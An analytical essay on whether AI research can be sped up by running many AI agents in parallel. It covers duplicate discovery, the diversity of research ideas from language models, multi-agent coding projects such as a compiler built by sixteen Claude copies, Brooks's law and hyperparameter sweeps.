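Easier communication between workers would not help with steps that must be done in order, and Liang argues that the most important steps in research are of this kind. Liang considers a person directing AI agents on a task in which a fixed fraction of the decisions are novel, meaning that the agents cannot guess what the person wants. The person specifies those decisions, checks the output, corrects mistakes and divides up the work. Liang assumes that the effort for each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a task twice as large needs twice the effort, even though better agents reduce the effort per decision.

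Liang then adds colleagues, each with their own agents. If E is the number of decisions, c the human effort per decision and n the number of people, the time taken is

cE/n + bn,

where b is the cost of coordinating with one more colleague, including the cost of integrating what that colleague's agents produce. Too few people leave too much work for each, and too many spend their time coordinating. With Liang's illustrative numbers for a task of 5,000 decisions, the best team has 100 people without AI and 18 people if agents multiply everyone's output by ten. The time falls only from 100 units to 55, because faster agents also produce more to integrate.

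Liang describes science as routine phases joined by a chain of conceptual breakthroughs, each of which depends on understanding the one before. Extra agents can speed up the routine phases but not the breakthroughs. If 90% of the work is routine and 10% is insight, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from extra agents to tenfold. Liang uses this to explain the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. Liang accepts that an AI thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could still get through a year of insights in a few days.

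The chain of dependent insights doesn't follow from the model. Liang assumes that decisions are roughly independent, and the formula for teams divides all decisions, including novel ones, among the n people. If that were true of scientific insights, a thousand researchers could take one each. Liang has to add the dependence between insights as a separate premise, and the paper's simulations cannot support it because they only calculate what follows from the model's assumptions. Liang also says that the linear growth in effort is more an assumption than a result.

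Some of the other assumptions may fail in AI research. If tests can check the output automatically, the work of checking no longer grows with the task. If agents learn during the task, fewer decisions stay novel, which Liang considers the most likely way for the model to fail. The model also leaves out AI systems that choose their own goals, so it is a poor guide to a laboratory where AI does all the research, although Liang applies the conclusion to that case too. Liang also cites as evidence the writer Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if parallel effort helped, laboratories would already have put thousands of researchers on their hardest problems. But laboratories may have had other reasons not to, such as too little compute to test what those researchers proposed.

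Some ideas need earlier results, as Wang's explanation of gates needed other groups' conflicting findings. But those groups had worked separately, so the history looks more like a network than a single chain, and only the longest path through it limits the speed of research.

Extra workers can also shorten the time between one insight and the next if finding an insight is a search. Suppose a project needs ten insights in a row, and each week-long attempt at the next one succeeds with probability 0.1. A lone researcher needs about 100 weeks. Twenty researchers who fail independently and recognise a success at once need about 11 weeks, and adding more can't bring the total below ten. But if the researchers are copies of one model that can't find half of such insights, the chance that it can find all ten is about one in a thousand, and adding copies doesn't raise that chance.

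## Generating ideas, and how often they are duplicated

Generating research ideas involves proposing them and choosing which ones to try. A thousand people can propose ideas at once, since none of them needs anything from the others. Choosing takes good judgement or an experiment, and experiments have to wait for available computers.

Adding proposers helps only if they propose different ideas. The exponent λ combines duplication with other losses, so this section covers duplicated ideas separately, first with a simple model and then with the record of who discovered what, and when.

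### Price's apple tree

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled duplicate discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) as 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Each man has a 0.999 chance of missing a given apple, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.368. On average, the men reach about 632 different apples, and two or more men reach for the same apple in about 264 of those cases.

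With N apples and m pickers, the expected number of different apples is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^m).

For 1,000 apples, this gives:

| Pickers | Different apples | Apples with two or more hands on them | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 394 | 90 | |
| 1,000 | 632 | 264 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 865 | 594 | 37% |
| 4,000 | 982 | 909 | 14% |

The table assumes a fixed crop. If new apples ripen, the result depends on what makes them ripen. Suppose 632 ripen every season whatever the pickers do. A thousand pickers then take 632 each season, and the tree starts every season with 1,000. If the number of pickers doubles, they take 865 in the first season, which leaves fewer apples for the second, when they take 711. By the fifth season they are back to about 632. The extra thousand pickers gain about 335 apples in total over those seasons and add nothing after that.

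Some research ideas become possible when faster chips arrive, and others when somebody publishes a result. To model the second kind, suppose that 1,000 ideas are available and that each different idea researchers pursue makes one new idea possible, so the supply stays at 1,000. If each researcher picks an idea independently at random, 2,000 researchers will pursue about 865 different ideas per round, 37% more than 1,000 researchers would. An idea that depends on a result can't be pursued in the same round as the work that produces the result, so some rounds must happen in sequence, however many researchers there are.

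Price's apple pickers also can't see, whereas researchers read one another's papers. Reading keeps some researchers away from ideas that others have already taken, but draws many of them towards the most attractive ones. If half of the 1,000 pickers choose at random among the 100 reddest apples and the rest choose at random among the other 900, the number of different apples picked falls from 632 to about 483.

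### How often scientists discover the same thing

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) calls discoveries that several scientists make independently "multiples". The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had published a list of about 150 of them in 1922. Many people took such lists to mean that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are looking. Merton pointed out that this theory was itself a multiple, since writers had been rediscovering it for over a century. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger claim from 1961, that all discoveries are in principle multiples and those made only once need a special explanation.

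Price thought the apple tree model explained Merton's data. Merton had studied 264 multiples. Two people or groups had found 179 of them, three had found 51, four had found 17 and five had found 6. The model predicts 184, 61, 15 and 3. The totals agree by coincidence, because the size of Merton's collection depended on how many cases he had gathered. Only the proportions can test the model, and they fit less well. Eleven of Merton's multiples had six or more discoverers, while the model predicts fewer than one.

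The tree example uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, equal chance of causing it. The psychologist Dean Simonton fitted it to lists of multiples in the late 1970s, estimating the average number of discoverers from the data instead of fixing it at one. Such a fit is useful because it estimates how many discoveries had one discoverer and how many had none, which no list contains. But the estimate depends on every discovery being equally easy to make. Merton's eleven crowded cases suggest that some were much easier than others, or attracted many more people.

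Lists of multiples show that independent discovery happens, as Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out, but they don't show how often, because nobody compiled them from a full set of discoveries. Clancy reviews studies that come closer to doing so:

- In 1966, 1.2% of 1,947 academics in a survey said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects met this fate.
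- In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in one database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently.
- Among US patents that inventors applied for between 1996 and 2012, at most 0.02% led to a formal dispute over who had invented something first.

These rates are far below the rate for Price's tree, where more than one picker reached for 264 of the 632 apples taken, or 42%. The rate would be 3% if there were about six pickers for every hundred apples. Doubling the pickers would then bring in 94% more apples, so duplication would hardly matter. A thousand times as many pickers would clear the tree, but the harvest would be only about 17 times as large, because the original pickers were already taking about 6% of the apples. So even if today's researchers rarely duplicate each other's work, a very large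 number of AI researchers might do so often, unless the supply of ideas grows too.

Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is much more common for ideas that people expect to be important. The average could therefore be 3% even if a few topics are very crowded.

### Five cases from machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually post papers online as soon as they finish them, so the dates of simultaneous discoveries are easy to compare.

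On 20 December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It introduced the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data into a few numbers and generate new data from such numbers. The model includes a random step, which normally blocks the error signal used in training. Kingma and Welling avoided this by drawing the random number separately, then shifting and scaling it by amounts the model can learn. On 16 January 2014, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted a paper with the same trick and nearly the same model.

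Three groups arrived at flow matching in the autumn of 2022. Flow matching trains a generator to turn random noise into an image by moving along a path from one to the other. Earlier methods of this type had to simulate the whole path during training, whereas in flow matching the model only has to learn the right direction at randomly chosen points along it. Xingchao Liu and colleagues posted their version, rectified flow, on 7 September. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden followed on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues, who gave the method its usual name, on 6 October. All three papers appeared at the ICLR 2023 conference.

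Speculative decoding makes a language model write faster. A small model drafts several words, and the large one checks them all at once, accepting or replacing them by a rule that preserves the quality of the text. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google posted a paper describing the method on 30 November 2022. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted the same method on 2 February 2023 and said they had developed it independently.

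Position interpolation lets a language model read longer texts than it was trained on. A model that has only seen positions up to 2,048 fails on later ones, so the method scales down the position numbers, for instance by labelling the 8,000th word as number 2,000. Researchers at Meta posted it on 27 June 2023. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev described the same method in a blog post that month, and Meta's researchers wrote that they had learned of the hobbyist's work just before their release.

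In the last case, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released the reasoning models R1 and Kimi k1.5 on the same day, 20 January 2025. Both had trained their models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers that a program could check, and both reported doing without the more elaborate search methods that many researchers had expected to need. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown with its model o1 that this general kind of training worked, but had not published the method. The release of o1 probably made the method easier for both companies to find at the same time.

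The first and last papers to present the idea appeared 27 days apart for variational autoencoders, 29 for flow matching and 64 for speculative decoding. Projects like these usually take months, so the later groups probably did not get the idea from the earlier papers. These cases show that two or three groups can reach an important idea independently at almost the same time. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because people remember them because the ideas succeeded.

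Most duplicates are probably invisible. A researcher who sees a rival's paper halfway through a project may drop the project without telling anyone. In a study of submissions to the ICLR conference, Huang (2026, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*) found that 71% of the 24,900 rejected papers never appeared on a preprint server or at any other venue. ICLR keeps its submissions public, but work that people abandon before submitting leaves no record.

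The five cases also show that duplicates can be useful, which the apple model rules out. Google tested speculative decoding on translation and summarisation with an 11-billion-parameter model, and DeepMind tested it on a 70-billion-parameter model that ran across many chips. Both groups reported that it at least doubled the speed of text generation, so the two papers together showed that the gain was not limited to one model or one team's code. Near-duplicates can also differ in useful ways. Moonshot's report covered images and ways of shortening a model's reasoning, while DeepSeek showed that the training could work even on a model that had not first been trained on worked examples.

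### Counting concurrent papers

Huang's study includes the only systematic count of simultaneous discoveries in AI so far. Huang searched 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 for pairs from the same year, by different authors, that later papers had used in similar ways. Of the 483,809 candidate pairs, 162 remained after Huang required both papers to have a clear topic and at least three citations from within the conference. The two papers shared a topic in only four of those 162 pairs. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. One explanation is that preprints circulate so early that a group that might have made the same discovery reads about it and cites it instead.

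The count is probably too low because Huang's check for independence accepts a pair only if neither paper cites the other. Researchers who learn of a paper with the same idea before publishing their own usually cite it, as Lipman's group cited both of the other flow-matching papers. By contrast, the physics study that Huang uses for comparison, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), counted 34 of 80 annotated papers as independent simultaneous discoveries because their authors mentioned their counterparts.

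Huang's results also look odd. Among the 80 closest pairs, the only one on a single topic consists of a paper about robots that learn which lengths matter for fitting objects together and a benchmark for safe robot hands, which look like different projects. The three flow-matching papers are also ICLR papers, but no two of them appear among the 80 as a same-topic pair.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better numbers, although it was designed to test whether AI models propose the research that people go on to do. As a human baseline, the study compared each paper from January to August 2026 in four areas of AI with the five most similar others from the same area and period. A language model judged whether any of the five shared the paper's problem, approach or research plan.

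| Area | Papers | Same problem as another paper | Same approach | Same research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 5,188 | 28% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Code generation | 3,375 | 25% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| World models | 1,867 | 25% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Automated research | 1,136 | 19% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

About a quarter of the papers shared a problem with another paper, but only 4% to 7% shared an approach. The 4% to 7% is a little above the 2% to 3% that Clancy considers plausible for other sciences. It could overstate independent discovery, because a paper from July may have built on one from February. It could also understate it, because the comparison covered only five neighbours per paper. These figures suggest that today's researchers often compete on the same problems but seldom use the same method.

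### How varied language models' ideas are

Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's ideas as well as each other's mistakes. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a system built on a language model generated 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Expert reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and that number had levelled off. The study counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Models and methods have both improved a great deal since then. *Nova* (2024) got 3.4 times as many unique ideas by having the model plan what to read before each round of proposals.

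The figure of 200 is also probably an underestimate, because answers to the same question can score as similar even when the ideas in them differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' answers to open-ended questions were 71% to 82% similar on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8 even when their ideas differed. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity in ideas is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

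A similarity threshold wrongly marks more ideas as duplicates when each new idea is compared with every earlier one. Suppose 1% of comparisons between different ideas score above a threshold of 0.8. After 200 earlier ideas, a new one has an 87% chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. The count of distinct ideas would eventually stop growing even if new ideas were still different from earlier ones.

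In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas into types. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, then had nine models propose ideas from the titles and abstracts of those works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ones. All nine models, from several companies, produced more of these ideas than humans did, so combining their output would not have matched the human mix of types. The prompt may explain part of the difference, since it included an instruction to look for gaps across the given papers, which invites ideas that connect them.

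Other studies differ on how much the variety of ideas can be increased. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts that push models towards unusual ideas. Individual ideas became more novel, but models from different companies still produced ideas in the same area, mostly digital technology. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reported more success with ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. Pooling models from several vendors raised diversity, as did giving the model random personas or design constraints. As the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range of possible products without levelling off. Student products may be easier to vary than research projects because a product idea doesn't have to be a plausible next step from the existing literature.

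Zhong and colleagues ran the largest test on research itself. They had agents based on six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then compared these with the 2026 papers. When the agents knew only which field they worked in, their proposals were very similar. In machine learning systems, proposals from the model K2 Horizon scored 49% on a measure of idea diversity. When each agent received its own topic, the score rose to 83%, close to the human papers' 85%. The comparison slightly favours the agents because it sets 300 proposals against 5,188 papers, and ideas in a smaller set have fewer near neighbours.

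Spreading the proposals out did not bring them much closer to what people went on to do. On average, they reached 18% of the level at which the human papers matched one another. The smaller sets put the agents at a disadvantage, since 300 proposals have fewer chances of a match. But when the researchers enlarged the sets for two of the models to the number of human papers, up to 17 times as many proposals, the matches rose slowly and then levelled off far below the human level. The proposals usually named a problem that people were working on but suggested a different way to solve it.

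### Research taste

An approach that nobody else takes could be a missed opportunity or a bad idea, so Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals with no human counterpart scored 47 for expected success, compared with 72 for human papers with no counterpart among the proposals. Such ratings depend on research taste, the ability to tell which problems and methods are worth pursuing. The proposals' scores are untested predictions, because nobody carried the proposals out.

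Predictions about untested ideas are not very reliable. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* split its reviewers into two halves and checked whether they agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst quarters. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The language models it tested as judges scored 43% to 53%. A system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) correctly predicted which of two ideas would perform better in experiments 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results to train models to make such predictions.

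A judge that picks the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time benefits only slowly from more proposals. If the true quality of ideas and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 between them. The judge's favourite out of 100 ideas would then be, on average, 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical idea. Someone who could run an experiment on every idea, and so always recognise the best, would get 1.5 standard deviations from only ten. The judge would need about 6,000 different ideas to do as well. With 4,000 proposals that contain only 200 different ideas, it would reach 1.1.

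Models look much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics card. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt set the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time than the experts to reach a comparable score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37).

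TasteVal covers only part of taste, because its problems came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the two models became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. It classed none as containing a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and 72% of the experts' work combined known parts. Forty hours on one card may favour people and models who reuse what works.

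Taste can partly replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same project. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If a researcher can confidently predict an experiment's result, they can skip it and use the machine for one whose result is uncertain.

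### Is generating ideas parallel work?

Proposing ideas is search-like work. Everyone can start at once, and the main loss is duplication, which the human papers suggest is small with today's number of proposers. Duplication is likely to be much larger among thousands of copies of one model, judging by how soon the matches in *IdeaTaste* levelled off. Giving each copy its own topic makes the work partly divisible and removes much of the repetition, but somebody has to choose the topics. Classifying the work this way is an inference, because the studies measured how varied the ideas were and none timed how long a larger group took to find a good one.

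Choosing among ideas can be divided among many workers, as a search can, only where testing them takes little time and compute. A hundred workers with the same taste will mostly pick the same idea, so beyond the first few, extra workers need machines to run experiments on. Ideas that build on earlier results must still be developed in sequence.

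## Writing research code

An idea for a better method must become a working program before anyone can test it, and all eight researchers Owen interviewed found coding and debugging slow. Programmers have divided this work among teams for decades, so they know a good deal about which parts can be done in parallel.

### Modules, interfaces and merging

Programmers split a program into modules, files or groups of files that each do one job. A module's interface specifies what it receives and returns. In a program like Wang's, every version of attention can receive and return the same kinds of numbers, so the rest of the program works with any of them. Once somebody has settled that interface, eight people could write the eight versions at the same time.

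Each person or agent normally works on a separate copy of the code using Git, which records saved changes as commits, and then merges their commits into the shared version. Git automatically combines edits to different places, but when two people or agents have changed the same lines, it reports a merge conflict and someone has to decide what those lines should be. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares three ways of merging two agents' edits: applying both, treating any conflict as a failure, and having a language model resolve conflicts.

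A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. If one programmer makes a timer return milliseconds while another writes new code that expects seconds, Git reports no conflict. To catch such errors, programmers rely on tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the results.

Conflicts increase with the number of workers editing the same file. In scripted trials, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) had between 2 and 32 agents rewrite one file at once, and n agents produced n − 1 conflicts. Warning the agents didn't help, because the warnings arrived after the edits. A planner that never scheduled conflicting edits at the same time avoided every conflict, presumably by making the agents take turns, which would make work on that file sequential.

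A programmer can write a well-specified new component with little coordination. Someone writing a new arithmetic test for language models needs a file of questions and a way to run the model, and nobody else's code has to change. Changing a training system to store numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory, is harder to divide among programmers. It affects the attention calculation, the step that updates the parameters, the code that shares work between graphics cards and the code that saves the model. Each programmer's choices constrain the others', and nobody can tell whether the change works until all the pieces are in place and a training run has started.

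### Brooks's law and AI copies

Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which became known as Brooks's law. He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and explained that the delay happens because newcomers need training, workers have to talk to one another, and some tasks can't be divided.

If every part of a job needs coordinating with every other part, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 links between them. Five workers have 10 links and fifty have 1,225, so ten times as many people have more than 120 times as many links. Each person has to keep up with 49 colleagues instead of 4.

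Training new people isn't enough to produce Brooks's law, even in his own example. Three people should finish a job of twelve person-months in four months, but the work planned for the first month takes two, which leaves nine person-months. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two do two person-months of work, so seven remain for five people. If the work divided perfectly from then on, they would finish 4.4 months after the start, earlier than the five months the original three would have needed. Brooks concludes that the project is just as late as if nobody had joined, which requires losing another three person-months to redividing the work and to longer testing.

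A new copy of an AI model already knows the programming language but not the project, so it has to read the code and any notes. Each copy uses tokens to do this, but no colleague has to stop work to train it, and a hundred copies can read the same notes at once. If Brooks's newcomers had needed no training and the work could have been redivided freely, five people would have finished the nine person-months of work in 1.8 months, just inside the deadline.

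Communication remains a problem when copies of a model work in parallel, because they share parameters but not what each has done in the past hour. They have to exchange messages, as people do. If fifty workers report only to a coordinator, they have fifty links instead of the 1,225 that would connect every pair, but the coordinator has to read fifty reports.

Tasks that can't be divided limit AI copies just as they limit people. Brooks considered debugging largely sequential, and he scheduled a third of a project's time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. By Amdahl's law, if extra workers made the coding instantaneous but could not shorten anything else, such a project would be only 1.2 times as fast.

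### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an experiment that encountered the third of these causes. Sixteen copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

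The agents had no coordinator and could not message each other. Each one worked in its own copy of the code and chose its own task, usually the most obvious next problem. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose again. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. A new session then started with no memory of the project, so Carlini had the agents keep progress notes for later sessions.

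Sixteen agents writing a compiler could easily divide the work while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent took a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile. Then they started on the kernel, which is one enormous program that either works or doesn't. Every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so the sixteen agents got no further than one would have.

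Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to handle the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. An agent that halves the suspect files each time needs about ten sequential builds to find one bad file among 1,000. But each agent had a different subset, so the agents found different faults and could fix them simultaneously. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required another technique.

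The agents and the kernel stayed the same, but the new test gave separate results for many parts of the kernel instead of one result for the whole. This approach needs a trustworthy reference, which limits its use in research. Someone rewriting a training program to run faster can check each rewritten part against the slow original, but a new method has no earlier version to compare with.

The run took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working kernel for three families of processor, though it relied on GCC for an early step on one of them. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini did not try the same job with one agent alone, so the experiment can't show how much time the other fifteen saved.

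### Hundreds of agents on one codebase

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had also tried organising agents without a leader, and abandoned it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before editing. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Removing the locks helped little. With no agent responsible for the whole project, agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

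Cursor then split its agents into planners and workers. Planners divide up the project, write no code, and can appoint further planners for parts of it. Each worker completes one task and doesn't communicate with other workers. With this structure, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and merged all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

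In a follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that when Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the whole system. Many agents tried to fix the same mistake, much as Carlini's had done with the kernel. Allowing a small, steady rate of errors let the other agents keep working. Hundreds of agents compiling at once also overloaded the machine's disk. A later run that split the browser into many self-contained packages spent far less time waiting and achieved several times the throughput.

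Cursor's next experiment showed, however, that throughput is an unreliable measure. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared an old and a new version of the system, with the same models and time limit. The task was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. With Grok 4.5, the old version made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, about 70 times the new version's pace, but most of those commits seem to have come from agents undoing and redoing each other's work.

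| Grok 4.5 runs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, three of them for the same component | 9 |

In the new version, planners had to make sure that no two of them were deciding the same question. Cursor also added a neutral agent to resolve merge conflicts, and split up files that had grown so large that agents kept making conflicting edits to them. Across four combinations of models, the new version passed 73% to 85% of hidden database tests after four hours, against 11% to 77% for the old one. Cursor was testing its own product, and it changed many things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. But the comparison shows that the same models can do very different amounts of useful work in the same time,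 depending on how they are organised.

Translating an existing program into another language is easier to divide. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun and now works at Anthropic, used up to 64 Claude agents at once to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. According to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the work took 11 days, compared with an estimated year for a small team of engineers. The old code specified exactly what each of the 1,448 files had to do, and Bun's existing tests could check the result.

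Even so, the first attempt failed within minutes, because agents sharing one copy of the code ran Git commands that discarded each other's unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies. He also spent about three hours beforehand settling translation rules with Claude, and tried them on three files before the agents translated the rest. Compiling took minutes, so he did not let the agents do it themselves. Instead, a single run of the compiler listed the errors, about 16,000 at one point, and the agents divided them up. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for later repairs, in which agents work on fixes in parallel while one process collects them, rebuilds the program once and retests it.

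### Studies of agent numbers

These projects each used one team size at a time. Wu, Liang and Hu (*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, November 2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight small web applications, such as a library system and a tool for booking cinema tickets. They kept the instructions, the roles (product manager, architect, engineer and project manager) and the model, a version of Kimi K2, the same. For each team, they calculated the average number of tokens per agent.

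Tokens per agent fell as teams grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents (six for cinema tickets) and then rose. Wu and colleagues interpret the minimum as the point where the overhead of coordination begins to outweigh the benefit of parallel work. The initial fall alone does not show a benefit, because tokens per agent would fall with every added agent even if the new agents did nothing. Total tokens rose with team size throughout, and faster than team size beyond eight agents, so sixteen agents used at least twice as many tokens as eight to build the same application. Wu and colleagues did not record how quickly the larger teams finished or how good their applications were.

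In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, a coordinator with specialist agents completed 85.7% of the required functions across five applications, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code, but took 215 seconds on average instead of 160. One application accounts for most of that delay. Brooks wrote that the maximum number of workers depends on the number of independent subtasks, and an application that an agent can finish in three minutes has few of them. Eight is probably a poor guide to a project like Bun, which has 1,448 files.

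Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave agents larger jobs, building whole programs from a specification. They compared a single agent with one that could delegate to up to twenty others, on 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. Delegating raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. The single agent did at least as well when given the same budget.

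The gain was larger on some hard tasks, but often because the team checked its work more. On a task to rebuild a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% when it was also told to examine the original program thoroughly before starting. A single agent using the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88%, and a team scored 2 points higher.

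Teams kept some advantage over single agents when Lyu and colleagues made both continue on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. The single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement, while the team wrote more modular programs and usually overtook it late in the run. The exceptions were runs in which the team's code broke.

### How far research code divides

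Most implementation work can be divided among agents, but the beginning and end are sequential. Someone has to settle the interfaces before the others can start, and the parts have to run together before anyone can find faults in how they interact. Some coding tasks also resemble a search. If the goal is to make one calculation faster and a test can time it in seconds, twenty agents can each try a different approach and the laboratory can keep the fastest version. This classification is inferred from how the large projects went, since none of them compared how long the same job took with one agent and with many.

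Coding a single experiment often takes only a small change to an existing program, which leaves little work to divide. Lyu and colleagues excluded benchmarks of small repairs for this reason, since a typical repair changes a few lines in one place. A laboratory with a hundred such experiments to code would probably do better to give each one to a single agent than to have a team work through them one at a time.

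## Designing and running experiments

Once the code works, a researcher still has to choose which versions to train, wait for the runs and decide what to try next. Extra workers can't shorten a run, so how well this work can be divided depends largely on how many experiments people can plan before any results arrive.

### Sweeps over settings

Researchers fix some settings, known as hyperparameters, before a training run begins. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Researchers can't calculate the best value in advance, so they do a sweep, in which they train the same model with different settings and keep the best. Sweeps are among the easiest research activities to run in parallel because no run needs a result from any other, so testing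 twenty learning rates on twenty machines takes about as long as testing one.

The simplest sweep is a grid, which covers every combination of a few values for each setting. Ten values for each of three settings require 1,000 runs. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that randomly chosen combinations find equally good settings in a small fraction of the computing time, because usually only a few settings matter much, and nobody knows beforehand which. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tries just three values of it, while nine random combinations try nine. By the best-of-k formula, sixty random combinations have a 95% chance of including one of the best 5%, however many settings there are.

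Stopping weak runs early saves much of a sweep's compute. Suppose there are 27 combinations of hyperparameters and a full run takes 27 hours. The researcher trains all of them for one hour, continues the best nine to hour three, the best three to hour nine and the best one to hour 27. This takes 81 machine-hours, compared with 729 for running everything to the end. But at each stage the machines have to wait for the slowest run. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) describes ASHA, which avoids the wait by continuing any run that ranks in the top third of those that have reached its stage so far, and reports using it with 500 workers. The winning run still takes 27 hours, though, and a combination that learns slowly at first may be dropped even if it would have won in the end.

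### Adaptive rounds

Researchers who design every run in advance cannot use early results to choose later runs. Suppose the error rises smoothly on either side of one best learning rate, with no noise. Nine evenly spaced runs divide the range into ten parts, and the best learning rate must lie in one of the two parts next to the run with the lowest error, which together make up a fifth of the range. Nine more runs within that fifth, and another nine after that, narrow it to 1/125 of the range. Choosing all the runs at the start would require 249 to get as close. The 27 runs form three adaptive rounds, meaning batches of experiments whose design depends on the results of the previous batch.

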